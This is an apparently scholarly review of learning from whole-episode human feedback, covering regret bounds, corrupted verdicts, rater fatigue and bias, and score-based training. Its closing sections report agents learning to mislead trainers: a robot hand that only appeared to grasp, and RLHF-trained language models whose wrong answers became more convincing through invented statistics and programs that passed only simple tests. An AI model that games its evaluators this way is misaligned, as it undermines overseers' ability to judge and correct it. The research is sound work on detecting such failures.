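These figures assume that the trainer never takes a break, that both answers are always equally likely, that earlier verdicts never help predict later ones, and that people err equally often on clips and sessions. They also measure only the number of bits, regardless of what those bits are about. For example, nine hundred verdicts on two-second clips may provide no information about whether an agent entered the right numbers in a memo.

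An agent can still learn a task from a few bits. Singling out one of the e-puck robot's 150 billion possible policies would take 37 bits, yet the robot could dock after five verdicts, which can distinguish at most 32 cases. There must be many policies that reach the goal, and the program already had information about what each action does, so the verdicts only had to indicate what the trainer wanted.

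### Working out the steps from the totals

Whether an agent can learn from verdicts on whole episodes depends on how an episode's worth relates to its steps. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) study the most convenient case, where the trainer's score for an episode is, on average, the sum of the values of its steps. Each episode then gives one equation whose unknowns are the step values.

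Suppose a robot carrying a glass takes only three kinds of step: steady strides, lurches and pauses. A trainer scores three walks of ten steps each.

| Walk | Steady strides | Lurches | Pauses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

The trainer scored only whole walks, never single steps, but only one set of values fits all three scores: 2 for a steady stride, −3 for a lurch and −1 for a pause. If the trainer had been slightly generous and given walk B 11 points, the values would have been 2.14, −3.06 and −1.26. With more walks than unknowns, no set of values fits every score exactly, so the program uses *least squares*, which picks the values whose totals come closest to all the scores together. The trainer's errors then tend to average out.

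Comparisons work in much the same way as scores. Walk A has one more steady stride than walk C, two fewer lurches and one more pause, so a preference for A suggests that the combined value of these differences is positive. It takes more comparisons than scores to estimate the value of a stride, a lurch or a pause.

The method fails if two kinds of step always occur together. Suppose the robot pauses once after every lurch to regain its balance, and never pauses otherwise. Every walk then contains as many pauses as lurches, and the scores show only that a lurch and a pause together are worth −4. Values of −3 for a lurch and −1 for a pause fit the scores, but so do −5 and +1, and a million more such walks would not distinguish the two pairs. Training with the second pair would go badly wrong, because the robot could earn points by standing still. Efroni and colleagues add a small penalty for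 large values, which here would split the −4 evenly, but that split is only a guess. A single walk with a pause and no lurch would show which pair is right. Their first algorithm therefore gives a bonus to policies whose mix of steps it cannot yet value from earlier episodes.

It also fails if an episode's worth is not the sum of the worth of its stages. Suppose the robot must pick up the glass, cross the room and put the glass down, with one right and one wrong way to do each, and the trainer marks only whether the glass arrived full. Only one of the eight combinations succeeds. A robot that gets two stages right gets the same mark as one that gets none right, so it cannot tell from its failures which stage to change.

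Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that the number of recorded episodes needed to learn such a task can double with every added stage. For 20 stages, their formula gives a minimum of 262,000 episodes for any method to guarantee a success rate within 12.5 percentage points of the best. This holds even if the recordings contain every right action at least half as often as the best policy would take it.

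### How the guarantees grow with episode length

Theorists measure learning by *regret*, which is the best policy's average result minus the agent's, summed over all episodes so far. If regret grows as √K, where K is the number of episodes, the average regret per episode shrinks as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

Efroni and colleagues proved such a bound for a total score per episode. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) proves one for a single success mark. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) bounds the regret for one preference between two episodes. In the table, H is the number of steps in an episode.

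| | Feedback | Main assumptions | Growth with H | Growth with episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | Total score | Step values between 0 and 1 that add up; finitely many states and actions | H^1.5 | √K |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Success or failure | Chance of success is a logistic function of known features; finitely many states and actions | H², plus a part that depends on the features | √K |
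| Pavlovic and colleagues | Which of two episodes was better | Bradley–Terry errors; similar steps have similar values and effects | Up to H³, times a factor of about e^H | Between √K and K |

All three are upper limits, so the actual loss may be lower. In the first row, doubling the episode length multiplies the bound by 2.8 but only doubles the maximum reward per episode, so it takes twice as many episodes to bring the loss back to the same share of the maximum.

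The constants in these bounds are also large. The e-puck's task had 16 situations, five actions and 80 steps. For a task of that size, the first row guarantees an average loss below 10% of the maximum only after about 65 billion episodes, even ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If the agent already knows what each action does, as the e-puck's program did, another bound lowers this to 640,000. The robot needed only five episodes because docking was an easy task, whereas a guarantee has to cover the hardest task of a given size. The theorems are more useful for showing what makes learning slow than for predicting how many verdicts a project will need.

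Efroni and colleagues point out that an agent could skip the step values and adjust its policy directly from the episode totals, but that when good behaviour is hard to find by chance, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

#### Success marks

Chatterji and colleagues give each episode a utility U, a weighted sum of its features, and assume that the trainer marks it a success with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U)). Suppose a robot can take a safe route, which leaves the utility unchanged, or a risky shortcut, which adds 2 or subtracts 2 with equal chances. If its walk so far has a utility of −2, its chance of success is 12% on the safe route and 26% on the shortcut. At a utility of +2, the chances are 88% and 74%. The best action therefore depends on how the episode has gone so far, so a policy that uses only the current state can be suboptimal.

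The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible utility. If almost all attempts succeed, or almost all fail, even a large change in utility hardly changes the verdicts.

The algorithm behind the √K bound may take too long to run, because it has to search among policies that depend on the whole history. A faster version has a bound that grows as K^(2/3), so halving the average loss takes eight times as many episodes. The faster version also assumes *explorability*, which roughly means that for every combination of features, some policy makes that combination clearly positive on average. The robot that pauses once after every lurch violates this assumption, because the number of lurches minus the number of pauses is always zero.

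#### Preferences

A preference discards even more information than a total score, because it doesn't show how much better one episode was. Pavlovic and colleagues study an agent that runs two policies from the same starting situation, asks which episode was better, and adds random variations to its estimated step values to keep exploring.

The factor of about e^H arises because the Bradley–Terry curve is flat at both ends. If each step is worth up to 1 point, two 20-step episodes can differ by 20 points, and the trainer almost always prefers the better one. The verdict would have been the same at 15 points, so it reveals almost nothing about the size of the difference. The factor is about 22,000 for ten steps and about 485 million for 20. It need not grow with length if the largest possible difference between two episodes is no greater for 20 steps than for ten.

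The number of comparisons needed also depends on how smoothly values vary. Halving the average loss takes about four times as many comparisons for very smooth problems and 64 times as many for problems of middling smoothness.

How much an agent loses without step-by-step rewards depends on the problem. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* identifies conditions under which feedback on whole episodes is statistically as good as feedback on every step, and proves that in other cases it is fundamentally worse.

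### When stored verdicts are enough

All three of these agents choose their next episodes, so they can try the missing case of a pause without a lurch. An agent that learns from an archive can't do this, but Ren and Xie show that it can still succeed if the archive covers what a good policy would do and the worth of an episode is the sum of the worth of its steps.

Coverage is measured by a number C. Each pair of situation and action has a ratio, which is how often the best policy would reach that situation and take that action, divided by how often the archive shows it. C is the largest of these ratios. If the best policy turns slowly at the door in half of all walks, but only 1% of the recorded walks show a slow turn there, C is at least 50.

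To get within ε points of the best policy's average total, their method needs on the order of

H⁴ × C / ε²

episodes, each with one score. No method can improve on the H⁴. With a reward for every step, the best known lower limit is H³, so Ren and Xie put the price of merging all the step rewards into one number at a factor of H.

Their hardest case shows where the H⁴ comes from. At each step the robot chooses between two actions, one worth slightly more, by Δ points. The trainer marks each episode pass or fail, and the chance of a pass is the episode's total points divided by H. Choosing the better action at one step therefore raises the chance of a pass by Δ/H, and detecting a change that small takes roughly (H/Δ)² episodes. A robot that guesses will, on average, be wrong on half of its H steps and lose HΔ/2 points. To bring the loss down to ε, the method has to detect differences of about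 2ε/H, and substituting this for Δ gives roughly H⁴/(4ε²) episodes.

The method fits step values to the scores, much as in the glass example, but it values each policy pessimistically. Among the sets of step values that fit the archive reasonably well, it favours one that rates the policy poorly compared with the recorded behaviour. Behaviour absent from the archive therefore doesn't earn credit just because nobody has marked it down. The Atari agents trained on frozen reward models lacked this protection, and several learned to exploit the models' errors.

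A version of the formula for stored preferences has the same form, but the effect of the flat curve is hidden in its constants. At a fixed scale, these constants grow exponentially with episode length. If a perfect and a hopeless episode always differ by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, whatever the episode length H, the formula instead multiplies the number of comparisons by about 10H².

### The cost of wrong verdicts

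Random errors mostly slow learning down, because a noise model can allow for them. Errors that follow a pattern are worse. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider the extreme case of an adversary who sees each verdict and can reverse a limited number of them. In their setting, the trainer compares each new episode once with the same fixed reference.

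For an agent that aims for the best average result, the bound on regret has two main parts. The first comes from ordinary uncertainty and grows with √K, where K is the number of episodes, just as it would without the adversary. The second grows in proportion to the number of verdicts the adversary reverses. Over 10,000 episodes, √K is 100, so reversing 100 verdicts, or 1%, adds about as much to the bound as ordinary uncertainty does. If the adversary can reverse a fixed share of all verdicts, the second part grows in proportion to K, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent improves.

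Ni and Lai are mainly interested in agents that must avoid rare disasters, so they maximise the average result over the worst few episodes. Reversed verdicts do more harm under this objective because they may concern those episodes. For an agent judged on its worst 5% of episodes, the part of the bound due to reversed verdicts rises by a factor of 20, and the rest of the bound by a factor of 4.5.

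The method gives less weight to verdicts on episodes unlike those already judged, because a wrong verdict on unfamiliar behaviour can shift the estimate most. In a small simulated task with 6,000 episodes and up to 20 reversed verdicts, this roughly halved the regret compared with weighting all verdicts equally. A third method, which made no allowance for an adversary reversing verdicts, sometimes did even better over 6,000 episodes, but its estimates of its own uncertainty became badly wrong once the adversary could reverse 80 verdicts. The experiment was too short to show when the more cautious method becomes the better choice. Its guarantee requires an upper limit on the number of reversed verdicts, which someone would have to guess for human trainers.

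### Getting more from each viewing

A verdict with more than two possible answers can carry more than one bit. A score from 1 to 5 carries up to 2.3 bits. A ranking of five walks has 120 possible orders, so it carries up to 6.9 bits. That is less than the ten bits that ten independent comparisons could carry, because some of the ten comparisons in a ranking follow from others. Chatterji and colleagues leave open whether rankings would also improve the guaranteed speed of learning.

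The trainer could also be asked for reasons. If the trainer could say "I preferred A because it lurched less", the program could separate the effect of lurches on the verdict from that of pauses, even though the two always occur together.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tested reason labels on a simulated robot that drives to a goal around obstacles. In 350 queries, people picked the better of two drives and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The learned reward was added to a written one with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. The researchers also tried a *smoothness penalty*, which discourages large or abruptly changing step scores and requires no human time. Three annotators later compared the drives without knowing which policy had produced them.

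| Reward model trained on | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Annotators' approval, weight 0.1 | Annotators' approval, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Verdicts and smoothness penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to the verdicts helped, but the free penalty helped more in every column. Adding reasons to the penalty improved success at one weight and lowered it at the other. It increased the robot's distance from obstacles at both weights, which fits the "safe clearance" label. The test used only four scenes, so differences of a few points mean little.

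The way the program used the reasons may have limited their value. It predicted them from an average over the whole clip, while a separate part of the network scored the steps. The two parts share what they learn about the clip, but nothing directly ties the reason "safe clearance" to a higher score for steps where the agent keeps its distance. A program that made this connection could probably learn more from the same labels.

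Extra questions are also much more worthwhile for long episodes, because the reader has already spent far more time on the episode than the questions will take. If ticking a reason takes four seconds, it doubles the time needed to judge a short clip. After a 20-minute session, ten yes-or-no questions at five seconds each add less than a minute and could provide up to ten more bits.

### People in the theorems

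The theorems give the number of episodes, not the hours a trainer spends watching them. By Ren and Xie's formula, the number of episodes needed to stay within a fixed percentage of the maximum total grows as H², where H is the episode length. If the time to watch an episode is proportional to its length, the total viewing time grows as H³, so doubling the episode length multiplies the viewing time by eight.

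By then the trainer may judge differently. The proofs assume that the trainer's values stay fixed and that a given difference in worth always gives the same chance of a correct answer. Efroni and colleagues describe users who become more negative about a product as they lose patience with questions about it, but their theorems don't account for this.

The formulas also usually hold the trainers' attention constant. Programs often select pairs of episodes on which people's verdicts would split evenly, because those verdicts are the hardest to predict. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that this can be a mistake. An even split may mean that the two episodes are equally good or that the trainers were barely looking, and verdicts from inattentive trainers are as unpredictable as coin tosses and reveal almost nothing about the reward.

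Lowering the reliability constant β in the Bradley–Terry formula can sharply reduce the information in a verdict. Suppose one episode is better than the other by 3, and each is equally likely to be the better one. With β = 1, the trainer picks the better one 95% of the time, and the verdict carries 0.72 bits. With β = 0.1, the trainer is right 57% of the time, and the verdict carries 0.016 bits. One attentive answer then carries about as much information as 45 inattentive ones, and a single answer doesn't show whether the trainer was attentive.

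## How trainers err, tire and are misled

Careless errors mostly just increase the number of verdicts needed, because right answers outnumber wrong ones in the long run. Errors that trainers share, or that one trainer keeps repeating, are more dangerous, because further verdicts reinforce the wrong answer.

### Slips and shared errors

Suppose several trainers independently judge each pair of walks, and the program uses the majority verdict. For one pair, each trainer has a 30% chance of picking the worse walk by mistake. For another pair, the camera angle makes the worse walk look better, and each trainer has a 70% chance of picking it.

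| Number of trainers | Chance of a wrong majority, random slips | Chance of a wrong majority, misleading camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 22% | 78% |
| 11 | 8% | 92% |
| 25 | 2% | 98% |

Trainers split 70/30 on both pairs, so any two of them agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) whether the majority is right or wrong. Agreement alone therefore cannot show which pair misleads people. Nor can the agreement rates between readers of computer sessions show, on their own, whether those readers were misled.

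Even random mistakes can ruin a training run of fixed length. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) had a simulated trainer teach a simulated robot arm to press a button, and reversed some of the trainer's verdicts at random. An existing preference-based method succeeded in 16% of attempts when 10% of the verdicts were wrong, and in 2.3% when 15% were wrong. They then started with a rough written reward, based on the distances from hand to button and from button to target, and used the verdicts to correct it. This raised success to 99% with 10% of verdicts wrong and 46% with 15% wrong. The method requires someone to write that initial reward, but it keeps guiding the robot when verdicts are wrong.

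Hiring more trainers helps less than the headcount suggests if they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use a formula from survey statistics to show this:

effective number of trainers = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of trainers, n is the size of each group that shares an employer or schedule, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts within a group. With 1,000 trainers in groups of 200 and an illustrative correlation of 0.1, the effective number of trainers is 48. Groups of 20 would raise it to about 345.

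A larger effective sample size makes the average verdict more precise but does not remove bias. Suppose 20% of verdicts come from people whose working conditions make them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of reply. The average preference shifts by 3 points, however many people take part.

Training can enlarge that shift. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, moving a preference from 50% to 53% takes a utility difference of 0.12. If training also penalises the agent for drifting from its original behaviour, with weight λ, the best policy multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by e^(0.12/λ). When λ is 0.1, a 3-point bias in the verdicts turns even odds into 3.3 to 1, so the agent gives the favoured reply 77% of the time.

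### How many rounds people tolerate

Researchers in *interactive evolutionary computation* were dealing with tired judges well before the first swarm-robot experiments. In this technique, a program produces a batch of designs, such as pictures, melodies or hearing-aid settings. A person scores them or picks favourites, and the program combines and varies the best to make the next batch, or generation. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveyed about 250 papers and reported that fatigue usually limits people to 10 or 20 generations.

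One generation can contain many judgements. In SBART, a program for making abstract pictures, the user chooses from 20 pictures at a time, so 20 generations would mean looking at 400. Each set of 20 fits on one screen, but users have to go through sounds, films and robot episodes one at a time, and their memory limits how many they can compare.

Takagi's limit describes how long people will normally continue, not how their accuracy changes over that time. He also notes that a person's judgements fluctuate even if they try to keep to the same standard. In simulations that used fluctuations measured in real people, this had little effect on the search, partly because any design the user cannot tell from the ideal one is good enough. That reason applies less to a robot that has to plug in a cable, where far fewer outcomes are acceptable.

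Shorter pieces can make judging less tiring. In a Japanese version of the survey, Takagi (2002) describes a music system whose designers found that judging whole melodies was too slow and tiring for the listener. They evolved phrases instead, much as later researchers cut robot episodes into clips, and collected verdicts while the melody was playing. Another approach, similar to a reward model, is to have a program predict the user's scores so that the user has less to do. Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006) did this in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*.

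Clearer questions help too. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that samples several sets of preferences the trainer might have and works out the best robot path for each. It also varies the scene, for example by moving objects on a table, to find a pair of paths whose comparison would be most informative. In a study, 25 people used this method and two others to teach a robot which objects or road surfaces to avoid. They rated it a median of 6 out of 7 for ease of comparison, against 5 and 4.5 for the others, and reported less mental workload. The learned preferences also matched the intended ones better, with median correlations of 0.97 and 0.78 on the two tasks, against 0.75 and 0.57 for the next best method.

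One of the rival methods was competitive on the road task in simulation, but people found its paths hard to interpret, a difficulty that a simulated trainer does not have. The study used only six comparisons per task, so it cannot show whether clear questions delay fatigue over hundreds of verdicts.

### Checking for fatigue and drift

One way to detect fatigue is to repeat some early pairs near the end of a session, with left and right swapped and without telling the trainer. Suppose a trainer at first errs at random on 10% of pairs. If the trainer judges the same pair twice in the first few minutes, the answers agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If answers from the last half hour agree with the early ones 68% of the time, the error rate has risen to 27.5%, because 0.9 × 0.725 + 0.1 × 0.275 = 0.68.

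This calculation assumes that the trainer still wants the same thing. A trainer who has learned to notice a slight limp will also contradict earlier answers, for a good reason. And a trainer who misreads a pair the same way both times will give the same wrong answer twice. Having the trainer judge the same pairs before and after breaks like those that exoskeleton wearers had could also show how much rest helps.

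Long sessions might also change what trainers prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who label text under prolonged stress come to favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over replies that move on to advice. They call this change a *rater state shift*, but it is a hypothesis and they report no measured effect. They acknowledge that direct evidence about preference labelling is limited. The evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material.

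The proposed audit uses records that labelling companies may already have, such as the time of each verdict and how many distressing prompts a worker has recently seen. If the hypothesis is right, workers' preferences should drift during a session, mostly on prompts about crisis, loneliness or loss, and should drift in similar ways among workers under the same conditions. If verdicts stay stable after allowing for changes in topic, instructions and model version, the hypothesis loses support.

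Outsiders lack the private data needed to test how exposure affects individual workers, but they can test whether a model's replies become unusually comforting on distressing prompts while staying ordinary on neutral ones. Even a clear pattern would not establish the cause, since a company may have designed its model to be emotionally engaging.

### What trainers take into account

Experiments usually call a verdict wrong when the trainer picks the episode with the lower reward, but people may be judging something else, since movements that score well can look clumsy or indirect. Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to compare clips of a simulated robot opening a window, and displayed each clip's total reward above it. They report that in comparisons like the example they give, most of the volunteers chose the clip with the lower total.

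Cao and colleagues do not say how often this happened, but people did it even though they could see the numbers. A benchmark that grades verdicts against a hidden reward would count these choices as mistakes, though they may not be mistakes if the buyer of a household robot cares how it moves.

Trainers may also consider what would happen after a clip ends. One clip might show a car on a short road along a cliff, and another might show it on a longer, safer road. If arriving by the cliff road is worth 1, falling is worth −1, and taking the long road is worth 0, a trainer who believes the car can manage the cliff road 90% of the time values it at 0.8 and prefers it. But if the trained car will manage it only 40% of the time, the cliff road is worth −0.2, and training on this verdict leads the car to take a bad risk.

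In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) replaced the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula with the advantages of the actions in a clip, calculated for the policy the trainer imagines the agent will follow. They then tested the effect of wrong beliefs with simulated trainers, in a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agents made random moves 0%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and each trainer assumed one of these four rates.

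The correct assumption about how often agents moved at random gave the best result at three of the four rates. When half of the moves were random, agents averaged −7.4 with a trainer who knew this and −8.5 with one who assumed they never moved at random. When 10% were random, the trainer who assumed no random moves got better results, 3.1 against 1.5.

The researchers also tested whether watching a video first could change people's verdicts. One group watched a simulated car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

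Checks on attention and data quality removed 113 of the 259 participants. One check required people to strongly prefer a car that drove normally to one that hit a guardrail. A further random cut left 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crashes was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious.

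The result is modest evidence that beliefs about an agent affect verdicts on it, because neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video and the analysis used only answers given with the highest confidence. Interacting with a robot can also affect verdicts. Suga, Ogata and Sugano (2008), in *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation*, found that people's preferences changed easily while they interacted with one.

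Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing trainers the agent's current behaviour before each round of verdicts. The recordings should be a fair sample, because a company that hid the agent's failures could steer the verdicts. Their human study showed that a video can change what people choose, but they did not test whether an accurate video helps people train a better agent.

### Scores for whole episodes

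A shift in a trainer's standards affects comparisons between two new episodes less than it affects scores, because the trainer applies the same standards to both episodes. But a program can reuse scores more widely.

In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), the trainer scores each complete episode from 0 to 10, and the program compares the scored episodes in pairs. It can form 44,850 pairs from 300 scores. It treats a small difference in scores as weak evidence that one episode is better and a large difference as strong evidence, so a scoring error of half a point has little effect.

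With simulated trainers, the method matched or beat *PEBBLE* on four robot tasks, although *PEBBLE* received more than three times as many verdicts. The method reduces the number of answers but not the viewing time, because each score covered a 300-step episode, while each *PEBBLE* comparison covered two 50-step clips. Three comparisons therefore show the trainer as many steps as one score.

Pairing each of 300 scores with the other 299 also spreads an error in one score to 299 pairs. Suppose a trainer becomes one point stricter after the first 150 scores. About half of the pairs, 22,500, then contain an early score and a late one, and all of these are biased in favour of the earlier episode. The agent has usually improved by the later episodes, so the program underestimates its progress.

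The scoring interface is meant to prevent this by showing trainers four earlier episodes with their scores. The current reward model rates two of them about the same as the new episode, and the other two contain similar movements. Trainers can correct old scores or skip an episode they find hard to judge. In a small test with people, about 300 scores were enough to teach a simulated arm to press a button. The test compared these trainers with a simulated trainer, not with people who gave comparisons or scored without seeing earlier episodes, so it is unclear how much showing those episodes helped.

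Scores therefore seem to work best when one trainer rates a moderate number of episodes and can see earlier examples. When sessions are long, or several trainers use different scales, having trainers compare two new episodes is probably safer.

### The hand that only seemed to grasp

An agent can also learn behaviour that misleads trainers. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a short account of the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle.

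Fresh verdicts usually stop an agent from exploiting a flawed reward model, but here the trainer saw the behaviour and approved of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* makes the general point that training on human verdicts can encourage an agent to do bad things that look better than they are.

The agent can learn to mislead the trainer without understanding cameras or intending to fool anyone. Suppose an untrained hand grasps the object in one attempt in 1,000, and in one in 100 only appears to grasp it because the hand blocks the view. The trainer approves 95% of real grasps, 90% of apparent ones and 5% of obvious misses. Each round of training changes the share of each kind of attempt in proportion to its approval rate.

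| Rounds of training | Real grasps | Apparent grasps | Misses | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% | 6% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 15% | 83% | 18% |
| 2 | 8% | 71% | 22% | 65% |
| 3 | 10% | 88% | 1.5% | 80% |

The trainer is as careful in the last round as at the start. The error rate rises because training removes the attempts that the trainer judges correctly and multiplies the ones that mislead. An error rate measured before training can therefore be far too low. The trainer approves real grasps slightly more often than apparent ones, but with these numbers real grasps would not outnumber apparent ones until round 43, because the trick was much easier to find.

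OpenAI solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the image, which made depth easier to judge. In the example, if such lines cut the approval rate for apparent grasps from 90% to 5%, real grasps would make up 87% of attempts after three rounds. A second camera could have the same effect. But someone first has to notice the trick, and an agent may still find a position that looks right from both cameras.

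### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how training changed people's ability to judge language models. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests.

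The researchers used 250 questions to compare each model before and after reinforcement learning. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, did not know which version they were judging, and never saw the same question twice. For the reading task, one model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another from general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models.

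Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests available for each problem, rather than using people's verdicts directly. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific judgements | Reading, general preferences | Programming |
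|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. In the first column, people were wrong more often than chance. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise does not come from a change in which questions it answered correctly.

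Laziness does not explain the result either. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the experiment, so the rise was not due to a few gullible people.

Before training, the reading model often argued for a wrong answer in ways that revealed the error, for instance by starting with one answer and ending with the other. After training, it argued more consistently and supported its arguments with invented statistics or selected quotations. The trained programming model made fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, so students relied more on tests, which the programs often passed. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator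 wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

These were small models answering single questions, and Wen and colleagues tested only one time limit per task. A more capable model might argue better for its wrong answers, but it would also have fewer of them. The programming result shows most clearly how training produces errors that judges miss, because both the reward and the people checked only simple cases.

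The problem arose even though the evaluators never knew which model they were judging. Researchers also tried an automatic detector that looked for signs of wrong programs in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the programs in this experiment.

When the researchers trained models with a more accurate reward, based on whether answers were correct, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. But someone who can check every answer automatically has little need for human verdicts.

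Longer inspection is the more practical option. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers for the reading task, so careful readers can settle such questions. But those people had not read the trained model's arguments, and the experiment did not test how much extra time would undo the arguments' effect. Reading a computer session carefully already takes 15 minutes or more, so extra time would be expensive there.

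AI assistance could speed up inspection by writing test cases, criticising answers or dividing a long task into parts. Wen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most research on such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. An assistant can also share the trainer's weakness. In 2026, Sun and colleagues found that models judging computer sessions relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work. Assistance is probably most useful when it provides evidence the agent did not write, for example by running a program on difficult inputs or opening the file the agent says it saved.
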